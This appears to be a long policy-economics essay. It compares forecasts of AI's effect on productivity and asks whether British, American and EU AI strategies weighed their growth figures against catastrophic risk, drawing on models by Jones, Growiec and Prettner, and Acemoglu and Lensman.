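The substantial scenario was compared with several published forecasts, including Penn Wharton's, to show that it is within their range. The comparison with Penn Wharton is wrong, because Penn Wharton expected a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035, which is smaller than the modest scenario's gain and comes five years later. The Goldman Sachs forecast is a closer match.

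The model leaves out catastrophic risks, financial crises, politics and rapid progress in robotics. It also assumes that the supply of capital responds quickly, because companies can build data centres in a year or two. Connecting them to the grid can take much longer, as Nscale found at Loughton.

### Reasons to doubt the low estimates and the high ones

Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low, mainly because it is based on the AI of 2023. The task ratings were for the language models of that year, and the two experiments tested an early version of ChatGPT and an early AI assistant for customer service. Acemoglu said in October 2026 that agentic AI, which carries out multi-step jobs by itself, had come faster than expected.

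Acemoglu's most outdated assumption is that only 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth handing to AI. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. This alone would cut the cost of a given task by two thirds annually, faster than the 50 percent decline at which 80 percent of exposed tasks become profitable. Firms also have to pay for reorganising work and checking results, so 80 percent may be too high. Even at 80 percent, with Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, the ten-year gain is only 2.3 percent. A much larger estimate requires assuming that AI can help with far more of the economy's work or save more on each task.

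The task-based estimates also leave out new products, and most leave out research. Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and cite the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which OpenAI's system solved in 2026. A proof adds nothing to GDP by itself, but the same ability may be worth a lot to a drug company or a chip designer.

Other errors make the estimates too high. Researchers tend to run experiments on tasks where they expect AI to do well. Acemoglu similarly argued that some tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, are hard for AI to learn because they have no clear measure of success. Allowing for these tasks lowered his estimate from 0.66 to 0.53 percent. He also warned that some new uses of AI, such as manipulating people online, could add to GDP while leaving the public worse off.

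Data from people who already use AI can be even more misleading. An analysis of conversations with Claude implied that Claude made people about five times as productive at the tasks they brought to it. Korinek and colleagues relied instead on trials inside companies, where the gains were about a quarter as large on the logarithmic scale they used. People bring AI the problems it is good at, and the conversations don't include the time they spend checking and correcting its answers.

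Adoption figures have a similar weakness. Late in 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but most of them used it for only a few tasks. Filippucci and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting only firms that use AI in their core business, but they generously assumed that those firms use it for every task it could help with.

Demand could also limit the gains. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) pointed out in *Miracle or Myth?* that the large documented gains are in coding, translation and writing, which make up only a fraction of the economy. How much these gains raise total productivity depends partly on whether customers want more code, translation and writing.

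The middle of the range, from a few tenths of a percentage point to perhaps 1 point of TFP growth a year, seems easier to defend than either end. Acemoglu's inputs are out of date, and forecasts above 10 percent require adoption on a scale that firms have shown little sign of. But this judgement depends on inputs that are changing quickly, and after a few more years of progress like that of 2026, the middle of the range could prove too low.

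### What productivity figures showed by late 2026

In April 2026 the IMF's chief economist said that no gain from AI was yet visible in macroeconomic figures. But American labour productivity has grown by about 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from about 1.3 percent from 2013 to 2019, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Optimists see the faster growth as the first return on AI and other new technology. CSIS considered the data too limited to settle the question and thought the pattern across industries gave little support to the optimists' view.

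The timing of the productivity pickup also doesn't fit AI as the cause. Carollo and colleagues concluded that the pickup mostly predates generative AI and probably has other causes, although they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. That rate was good by the standards of the 2010s but at the low end of the range for the previous two years, when AI was spreading quickly.

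This is roughly what most of the models predict. If AI was doing 1.4 percent of the work in mid-2026 and raised productivity in that work by 35 to 57 percent, American TFP was 0.25 to 0.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Labour productivity was perhaps 0.4 to 0.6 percent higher. Spread over the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, that comes to 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, or between a tenth and a sixth of the pickup that CSIS describes. Penn Wharton's figure for 2025 alone was smaller, at 0.01 points.

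Gains of this size are impossible to pick out because productivity growth varies so much from year to year for other reasons. The next table shows roughly how long a steady gain would take to show up. It assumes that ordinary yearly swings have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and that the gain must be twice the statistical error. The number of years needed is then (2 ÷ gain)², with the gain in percentage points.

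| Extra growth, points a year | Example | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Acemoglu, as labour productivity | 400 |
| 0.2 | IMF estimate for Europe | 100 |
| 0.4 | OECD, UK, slow adoption | 25 |
| 1.3 | OECD, UK, fast adoption | 2 to 3 |
| 3.4 | substantial scenario, growth in 2030 | less than 1 |

The calculation is generous because it assumes we know how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Even so, it shows that aggregate figures can rule out large effects but can hardly confirm small ones. By late 2026 there was enough data to reject the claim that AI had already added several percentage points a year to American growth, but not enough to distinguish between Acemoglu's forecast and the OECD's, since even the OECD's fast scenario follows an S-curve with only small gains in its first years.

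AI's effect on growth will take longer to detect in Europe. If AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, the increase won't be visible in the EU's total growth figures for decades, and a government that claims to see it after two good years will probably be mistaking noise for an effect. Studies that compare firms or industries that use AI with similar ones that don't are more likely to find an effect, but they can overstate it because well-run firms adopt new technology first and would have done better anyway.

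Measured productivity can also be too high or too low. Syverson (2026) describes AI as plausibly the newest general purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and notes that earlier ones led to faster productivity growth. In earlier work, Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock argued that such technologies can lower measured productivity at first. Firms spend months retraining staff and redesigning their work, and statisticians count the cost but leave out most of the resulting skills and processes. The figures also leave out most of what people do with AI at home.

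Capital deepening (more capital per worker) raises labour productivity, so the data-centre boom can inflate the figures. Labour productivity also rises when firms lay off their least productive workers. Total factor productivity (TFP) avoids some of these problems, but to calculate it economists have to estimate the value of capital, which is hard when the price of computing power changes so fast.

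The three Anthropic Institute scenarios start from the same place in mid-2026, and before then their GDP levels differ by only a few tenths of a percent. They diverge almost entirely after 2027. We would therefore see weak figures in 2026 whether AI stays a minor technology or transforms the economy by 2030. The scenarios become much easier to tell apart by 2029. In the substantial scenario, American growth would be heading for more than 5 percent a year, faster than in any year of the dot-com boom.

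## Whether governments counted the cost of catastrophe

A government needs an estimate of what an AI disaster would cost, even if only a range or a scenario, to weigh the chance of one against the growth from AI. The main British, American and European documents discussed so far do not give one.

| Document | Economic benefit | Cost of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford's plan, January 2025 | £400 billion by 2030 | none |
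| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | no figure | none |
| Digital Omnibus staff document, November 2025 | up to €5 billion by 2029 | none |
| Council of Economic Advisers, January 2026 | GDP higher by 1 to "more than 45 percent" | none |

These are only the central documents the three administrations published, and officials may hold unreleased estimates. But none of these documents gives an estimate of catastrophic risk to compare with the growth figures.

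### What the asymmetric bet compares

Clifford came closest to a comparison. He judged that the risks of underinvesting and underpreparing "seem much greater than the risks from the opposite", and called investment an asymmetric bet, a term investors use when they could lose a little or gain a lot. His argument covers the first two rows of the table below but not the third.

| | Britain invests | Britain holds back |
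|---|---|---|
| AI progress slows | wastes some money, still gains from today's AI | saves the money, loses those gains |
| AI progress continues safely | has a stake and some influence | other countries make the decisions |
| AI progress continues and ends in catastrophe | not considered | not considered |

The omission matters only if British investment changes the chance of catastrophe. If it does not, the third row is equally bad in both columns and Clifford's conclusion stands. Investment could also make a catastrophe less likely, and Clifford hoped that a stake in advanced AI would give Britain influence over the technology's "values, safety and governance". He therefore needed to estimate how much his plan would change the risk, which is harder than estimating the risk itself.

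Suppose the invented economy of 1,000 units spends 5 units a year on AI and has an even chance of gaining 50. The expected profit is 20 units. If a catastrophe would destroy all 1,000 units of output, the spending stops being worthwhile once it adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. This break-even risk would be much lower if the calculation also counted deaths, because governments value preventing a death at many times one person's yearly output.

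Even so, one medium-sized country probably adds much less than 2 points, so the bet could still be a good one for Britain. But if 50 such countries make the same bet and each adds 0.1 points, the total is 5 points. Each country then has an expected loss of 50 units against its gain of 20, even though its own investment made little difference.

Clifford also used different assumptions for gains and losses. He expected the computing power used to train frontier models to grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029, as it had in the previous five years, and thought AI would then dominate economic performance and national security. He based his case for British "national champions" on that forecast. AI that powerful would also be more dangerous than the AI of 2025, but he didn't use the forecast to estimate possible losses.

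Most of his 50 recommendations have little to do with catastrophe. Using AI to read chest scans or plan lessons doesn't bring anyone closer to losing control of it. An estimate of the cost of catastrophe would have been most useful for the few measures meant to advance frontier AI, such as the Sovereign AI unit.

One other recommendation could have created a direct public cost. Clifford wanted ministers to consider a central body that could override sector rules for AI trials and would take on "liability for all related risks". He did not estimate the likely claims, as an insurer would before accepting such a liability, though he suggested starting with small pilots, which would have limited the cost.

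### The law Britain promised

The plan called for more safety work, and the government agreed. In its reply to Clifford, the government promised to confirm the AI Safety Institute's funding in later Spending Reviews and to make the institute a statutory body, but the reply included no money for it. The government also said the technology department would consult on a law to protect people from "the critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models. It gave spring 2025 as the delivery date.

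This was a smaller promise than Labour had made before the 2024 election. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* quotes the party's manifesto pledge of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By January 2025, the Labour government was committed to consulting on proposals.

No bill on powerful models followed. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 announced 37 bills but no further regulation of AI, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products in regulatory "sandboxes" with temporarily relaxed rules, as Clifford had proposed.

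That autumn, after Andy Burnham had become prime minister, more than 70 MPs and peers asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law the same month. In its response on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators.

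In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a different reason for not legislating. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can train models on licensed material, and those who copy without a licence usually risk a civil lawsuit, not prosecution.

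If Narayan was right about what Britain can build, domestic AI development adds almost nothing to catastrophic risk, and the government did little harm by not estimating the cost of that added risk. But Britain would then also have little chance of having the frontier companies Clifford wanted, which would reduce the gains from its opportunity-first policy. Britain's limited ability to build AI would also do little to protect it from AI developed abroad.

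On 30 November 2026 Burnham warned that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, but gives no probability or cost for the danger. He told MPs that common international principles should come before a British law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that the government had no timetable for such a law, more than a year and a half after the consultation was due.

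### Counting advanced AI only as a gain

In the United States, by contrast, the Council of Economic Advisers did discuss AI that can do everything people can. It put Robin Hanson's estimate for such an economy at the top of its range of GDP effects but left the technology's wider implications out of scope. Readers therefore saw the estimated gain from such AI without the losses that might come with it.

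A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that AI stays limited and raises GDP by 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance of AGI, which raises it by 45 percent. The expected gain is 7 percent, and about a third of it comes from AGI. The table shows what happens if some share of the AGI cases end in a catastrophe that destroys all output. The calculation covers a single year's output.

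| AGI cases that end in catastrophe | Expected gain from AGI | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| not counted | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| 31% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 50% | −1.4% | 3.4% |

AGI stops adding to the expected gain when 31 percent of the cases end in catastrophe. Counting deaths would make that threshold much lower. The Council made no arithmetic error, because it didn't calculate such an average. But anyone who quotes the top of its range, "more than 45 percent", is relying on a scenario whose dangers the Council set aside. The Council could have left AGI out of the table along with those dangers, or included both its gains and its losses.

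The Council of Economic Advisers treated regulation similarly. Its discussion of deregulation lists the harmful effects that excessive rules can have on prices, competition, innovation, start-ups, jobs and poverty, and repeats its estimate of the growth that deregulation would bring. It doesn't mention any harm that the rules prevent. Most of those rules have nothing to do with AI, but the same paper describes President Trump's December 2025 order against state-level barriers as part of the deregulation effort. This approach would count the economic harm done by a state AI law, but not any reduction in the risk of a serious AI accident.

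### Lost protection in the Digital Omnibus

The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus don't account for lost or delayed protection, and a modest amount of harm could cancel them. The highest estimate for the AI Act changes, €433 million a year, is about €1 for each of the EU's 450 million people. If weaker or later rules caused an extra loss of €10,000 each for about 43,000 people a year, or one in 10,000, perhaps because faulty systems rejected their job or loan applications, the losses would equal the savings. It is unclear whether the changes would do that much harm, but officials would have needed an estimate of the harm to know whether the savings were worth it.

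The proposed delay covered the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but not its separate provisions on "systemic risk" from the most powerful general-purpose models. Properly costing the lost protection would therefore mostly have meant estimating ordinary harms, for which there is more evidence than for catastrophic ones.

### What the appraisal rules ask for

British officials already had a number called "catastrophic risk". Departments use the Treasury's Green Book to appraise spending and policies, and they discount future benefits because people generally prefer to have them sooner. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting builds the yearly rate like this:

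3.5% = 0.5% for impatience + 1.0% for catastrophic risk + 2.0% because people will be richer

At a discount rate of 3.5 percent, a benefit of 100 units in ten years is worth 71 today, compared with 78 if the rate did not include an allowance for catastrophic risk.

This allowance is no substitute for costing AI risk, because it covers background events, such as natural disasters, that are not directly connected to the project. It reduces the value of a data centre and a bypass by the same proportion, so it can't show that one project makes a disaster more likely than another. It also covers only the project's own lost benefits. If an AI catastrophe destroyed the rest of the economy too, the loss would be hundreds of times larger than the value of any one data centre. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) contains an independent review of the rate and the Treasury's response.

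The Green Book would let officials take better account of an AI catastrophe. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, the revised edition tells decision makers to consider risk, uncertainty and effects they can't express in money, and warns them against judging value for money by one headline number. An official could therefore describe a catastrophe in words and explain how a policy might affect its likelihood. However, decision makers can easily give a few paragraphs of description less weight than a precise-looking figure of £140 billion.

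It is less clear whether a national strategy has to be appraised this way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) includes policies among the "proposals" officials can appraise, and says the effort should match the proposal's scale, cost, complexity and risk. By that standard, a plan to transform the economy with AI deserves extensive appraisal. But Clifford's report was independent, and detailed appraisals come later, for individual projects. For example, the government's response said the technology department would begin the business case for a new supercomputer.

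This division of work suits most spending but is a poor way to assess catastrophic risk. Officials writing the business case for one supercomputer can reasonably conclude that it adds almost nothing to global danger, and officials writing the next one can conclude the same. If they look only at individual projects, nobody assesses how the whole strategy affects the risk. The Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) describes a related difficulty, that transformational projects aim to change conditions that forecasters assume will hold.

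American rules leave a similar gap. Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulatory analysis, asks agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations and, where possible, how likely the different outcomes are. The 2003 version, which Trump restored in January 2025, also describes break-even analysis. When an agency can't value an important effect, it can calculate how large the effect would have to be to change the decision. This method would suit catastrophic risk well. But the circular applies to regulations, not to America's AI Action Plan, which lists policies for agencies to carry out later.

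The EU's Better Regulation guidelines call for an impact assessment when a Commission initiative is likely to have significant effects and officials have a real choice between options. Under the accompanying toolbox, they should consider a risk's likelihood and severity. A Communication that only sets a direction, like the Competitiveness Compass, doesn't usually need an assessment. The case for an assessment was stronger for the Digital Omnibus because it proposed changes to the law, but the Commission published a staff document instead of a full impact assessment.

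### The case for leaving the risk uncosted

The best defence is that nobody knows the probability. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10 percent within the next decade. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* also gives Burnham's reply in Parliament, in which he agreed that AI poses risks to national security but said it could also help to keep people safe. Many other people consider Hubinger's estimate far too high. (By coincidence, the Treasury's 1 percent a year also comes to about 10 percent over a decade, but it covers many other kinds of disruption.)

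The government's own experts, who test these models, didn't give a probability of catastrophe either, so the Treasury could hardly be expected to produce a good one. The AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript in which the prime minister read out parts of the letter. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

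A bad estimate of the probability of catastrophe could also do more harm than none, because it would make a calculation look more scientific than it was. An official who wanted to approve a project could choose one in a billion, and an opponent could choose one in ten.

But ministers didn't hold the growth figures to the same standard. Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by more than a hundredfold, and the British government still published the top of one range. Estimates of catastrophic risk probably vary even more and rest on less evidence, so it would be reasonable to present them more cautiously, as wide ranges or break-even figures, which don't depend on agreement about the probability of catastrophe.

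Climate policy offers a precedent. In April 2025, three months after Clifford's plan, the environment department added a set of standard climate scenarios to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2013). An official planning a flood barrier can test it against several possible climates without deciding which is most likely. AI scenarios would be much cruder because they would lack the decades of measurements that climate scientists work from, but they could at least show which policies look bad under pessimistic assumptions.

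Ministers could also argue that a strategy sets a direction and that appraisal comes later. Governments do generally work this way, which is a good reason not to expect a full cost-benefit analysis in a plan with 50 recommendations. It is a weaker reason for publishing the benefits without the costs. The British plan included a figure of £400 billion in benefits, so its author evidently thought a strategy could contain economic estimates.

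Governments also paid for safety separately. Burnham's government set aside £500 million in its 2026 Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. It makes sense to have specialists work on safety while other officials promote adoption. This money probably did more good than a speculative estimate in Clifford's plan would have.

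Still, a budget shows what a government spends on protection, not how much harm it expects. Suppose the £500 million were meant only to prevent a catastrophe that would cost Britain one year's output, about £2,600 billion. The spending would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.02 percentage points, or about one in 5,000. Hubinger would presumably want to spend far more, while someone who put the total risk at one in a million would want to spend the money on something else. Without an estimate of the risk, it is hard to tell whether £500 million is far too little or already generous.

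### Did the safety-led policies count lost growth?

The governments that put safety first in 2023 and 2024 didn't do much better at estimating the economic cost of precautions. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It contained no estimate of how much precautions might reduce growth. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, didn't include one either.

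Those measures probably cost little. A declaration doesn't stop anyone from building anything, and reporting test results costs little compared with training a frontier model. A law that delayed powerful models by a year could cost much more. If AI were adding 1 percentage point a year to growth, a one-year delay would leave output about 1 percent lower than otherwise for as long as the delay persisted. In Britain that is roughly £26 billion a year. Anyone who proposes such a law should be willing to discuss that cost, just as those who promote AI should discuss the risk.

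The EU went further than the others. Before proposing the AI Act, which became law in 2024, the Commission estimated companies' yearly compliance and verification costs, and its officials later reused that estimate for the Digital Omnibus. The estimate left out products that companies would abandon or never start, which the IMF's later work suggests could be the larger loss.

Politicians on the safety side can also avoid counting the cost of catastrophe, as Labour did. Its January 2025 response to Clifford said that a law on powerful models would provide certainty and so "help kickstart growth". This may be true, since companies complain about unclear rules, but the response presented the law as good for both safety and growth without giving a figure for either.

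The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, made the closest official attempt to consider growth and catastrophe together. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, it published five scenarios for AI in 2030. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", AI systems are very capable and the economy changes rapidly, but there are serious doubts about whether people can keep control. In "AI Disappoints", the gains and dangers are both smaller.

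The scenarios had no probabilities or sums of money attached, but they included a link missing from the growth figures: more capable AI can bring both larger gains and larger risks. A government that expects the most growth should therefore usually expect more danger as well. By the time Clifford's plan came out fifteen months later, an economist could have used the five scenarios to estimate a range for output in each. The Anthropic Institute later did something similar with three scenarios for the American economy, although its model also left out catastrophic risk.

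## What economists find when they weigh growth against catastrophe

A few economists have weighed growth against catastrophe, a comparison the government strategies left out. The most cautious attempt is a chart of American GDP per head up to 2050 in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, which Wynne and Derr published in June 2025. Both work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the American central bank.

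One line on Wynne and Derr's chart continues America's growth since 1870 of about 1.9 percent a year. On another, AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which leaves each person a few thousand dollars better off in 2050. A third line rises steeply because machines learn to produce everything, and a fourth ends in human extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving much weight to either extreme and attached no probabilities to them, so the chart can't show whether a few thousand dollars per person would be worth a small chance of extinction.

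### A rule for when to stop

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, worked out a way to answer that kind of question. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined that people can run a powerful AI for as long as they like. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a rate g, but also brings a probability δ of killing everyone. They should keep using it until:

v = g ÷ δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of life worth δ × v and extra consumption worth g, so people should stop when the two are equal. Jones valued a year of life in America at about $250,000 and put yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, which makes v roughly 6.

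The rule also gives a rough break-even risk for the Dallas chart. An extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years makes people about 3 percent richer. If that gain is permanent and v is 6, an extinction risk of about 0.5 percent cancels it out.

Jones considered much faster growth, with AI raising consumption by 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, g ÷ δ is 10, and people should use AI until they are rich enough for v to rise from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2 percent, g ÷ δ is 5, which is already below v, so they should never start. Jones called both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody knows enough about AI to choose between them.

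How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so all future doublings together add only twice as much as the first. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent.

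| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

As people get richer, more money does less for them and they have more to lose by dying. That is why the accepted risk falls sharply between the first row and the second. For the same reason, people in poor countries could reasonably accept a gamble that people in rich countries would refuse.

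Jones's second model has a single risk at the moment people adopt AI. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1 percent. In the model's units, life today is worth 6 and life with unlimited consumption is worth 7. After discounting future years, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide about half of that gain without AI. AI therefore adds only about half a unit out of 7, or roughly 7.1 percent.

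Jones thought values of γ above 1 were more sensible. If γ is 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a conclusion he found unappealing.

### If AI also lengthens life

The answer changes if AI cures diseases. Jones supposed that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking in each case.

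| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, so they can make up for a much larger risk. Halving the death rate would justify about a 25 percent risk of death even if AI added nothing to growth.

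This is the best economic argument for accepting a substantial risk, but it depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the dangerous AI is the only way to get the longer lives. If narrower, safer systems could find many of the same cures, the dangerous one would add much less benefit. The second is that a 10 percent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledged that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and that this view could lower the acceptable risk.

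When Jones lowered the discount rate to give the future more weight, the tolerated risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2, because there is more future to lose. With longer lives, however, the tolerated risk jumps to 91 percent. The model fixes the birth rate, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with the same number of births each year, Jones got 50 percent. Results this high seem to me a better reason to doubt the model than to accept the risk.

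### Why another model tolerates far less

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reached a much lower figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025. They compared ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with growth of 30 percent under an AI that has taken over the main economic and political decisions. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, they calculated that the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction was 0.28 percent, rising to about 45 percent with γ at 1.

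Jones used the same kind of utility function as Growiec and Prettner, so γ alone can't explain why their answers are so far apart. They differ more in how good they assumed life already is. Jones set the value of a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measured consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their published results fit a starting point of about 47,000 times subsistence. That number would make sense as a rich country's yearly consumption per person in dollars, but as a multiple of subsistence it implies that a person can survive on about a dollar a year.

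When γ is 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. People in the model are already so well off that even growth of 30 percent a year can barely improve their lives. The last column below shows the results recalculated with Jones's value of six and everything else unchanged.

| γ | Tolerated risk in Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years of consumption |
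|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So the 0.28 percent figure is fragile. The 16 percent figure isn't reliable either, because it depends on growth of 30 percent a year, far faster than any large economy has grown.

Growiec and Prettner added a possibility Jones had left out, that an AI could be safe at first and become dangerous later. In their baseline, the acceptable chance of extinction after 50 years is 1.2 percent, about four times the acceptable immediate risk. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter of the same loss today. It is questionable to apply this normal treatment of money to the lives of people who will be alive then.

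In the model, with γ at 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because with growth of 30 percent a year they would be back to today's consumption within about seven years.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Two years after his first paper, Jones (2025) assumed in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that companies would build advanced AI anyway, and asked how much people should spend to make it safer. He started from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. This shows that a country will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk of that size, though Jones didn't claim that the amount was right.

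American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, which is about $85,000. Spread over 10 or 20 years, it comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year, if the money removes the whole risk.

Jones's baseline assumes that spending is less effective. Jones assumes a risk of 1 percent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concluded that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

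The baseline figures are inconsistent. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to mix its units, so that people spend for ten years but the model counts only one year of lost consumption. If it counted all ten, the best level of spending in the baseline would be zero.

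With the units corrected, Jones's argument still holds for people who think the existential risk from AI is high enough. Optimal safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP if the risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent of GDP if it is 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. People who trust that survey can keep his conclusion, but those who think the risk is 1 percent need evidence that safety spending works better than he assumed.

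Small budgets for reducing catastrophic risks from AI are probably effective, because the first projects in a neglected field tend to be the most useful. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $50 million on reducing these risks in 2020. Spending 0.1 percent of American GDP for one year would cost $85 a person, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in 118,000.

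None of this depends on valuing people who haven't been born. Shulman and Thornley argued in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes in general. They thought democratic governments couldn't base policy on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the distant future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

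### The case for adopting AI slowly

A government can also reduce the risk by slowing adoption while people learn how dangerous the technology is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The technology may lead to a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided cyber attacks. If it does, some sectors can't switch back.

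In the model's example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20 percent. If it is, the disaster takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Each year without a disaster therefore lowers the chance that one is still to come. By the model's formula, that chance falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40.

The best policy is to wait for much of this good news before adopting widely. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. Under the formula, adoption is still below 6 percent of sectors after 20 years in both cases. The British government's middle scenario, by contrast, has 47 percent of firms using AI by 2034.

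In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Harm rises with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Most of the value of fast growth also lies far in the future, so a short delay loses relatively little.

Acemoglu and Lensman chose large damages, between one and five times the output of each sector. When the damage is smaller than the sector's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. They also assumed that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. But we find many faults in software by using it, and they accepted that this could justify early experiments. We also learn little by waiting if the danger appears only once a much more capable system exists. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate how the argument works and would make poor targets.

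In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm it causes. They suggested a "regulatory sandbox" that lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely but keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a longer safety record. By contrast, the sandboxes in Britain's Regulating for Growth Bill are meant to relax rules.

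### A break-even calculation for Britain

The British government's own growth figure is enough for a rough version of the comparison. Read as an amount added to GDP each year, the £47 billion grows to £470 billion by the tenth year. The ten years add up to:

£47 billion × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = £2.6 trillion

The cost side needs a value of a prevented fatality, the sum a government uses in appraisal for reducing small risks of death enough to prevent one expected death. A minister's answer in the UK Parliament's *HC Deb 24 July 2002 vol 389 cc1242-3W* (2002) put it at £1.14 million in 2000 prices. According to a reader's letter by Francis, *£2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society* (2018), the value for a fatal accident had reached about £2 million by 2018. The transport department publishes its current values in the *TAG data book*, a set of tables for appraising transport projects.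 A round £2.2 million is a reasonable assumption here, though it is not the official figure.

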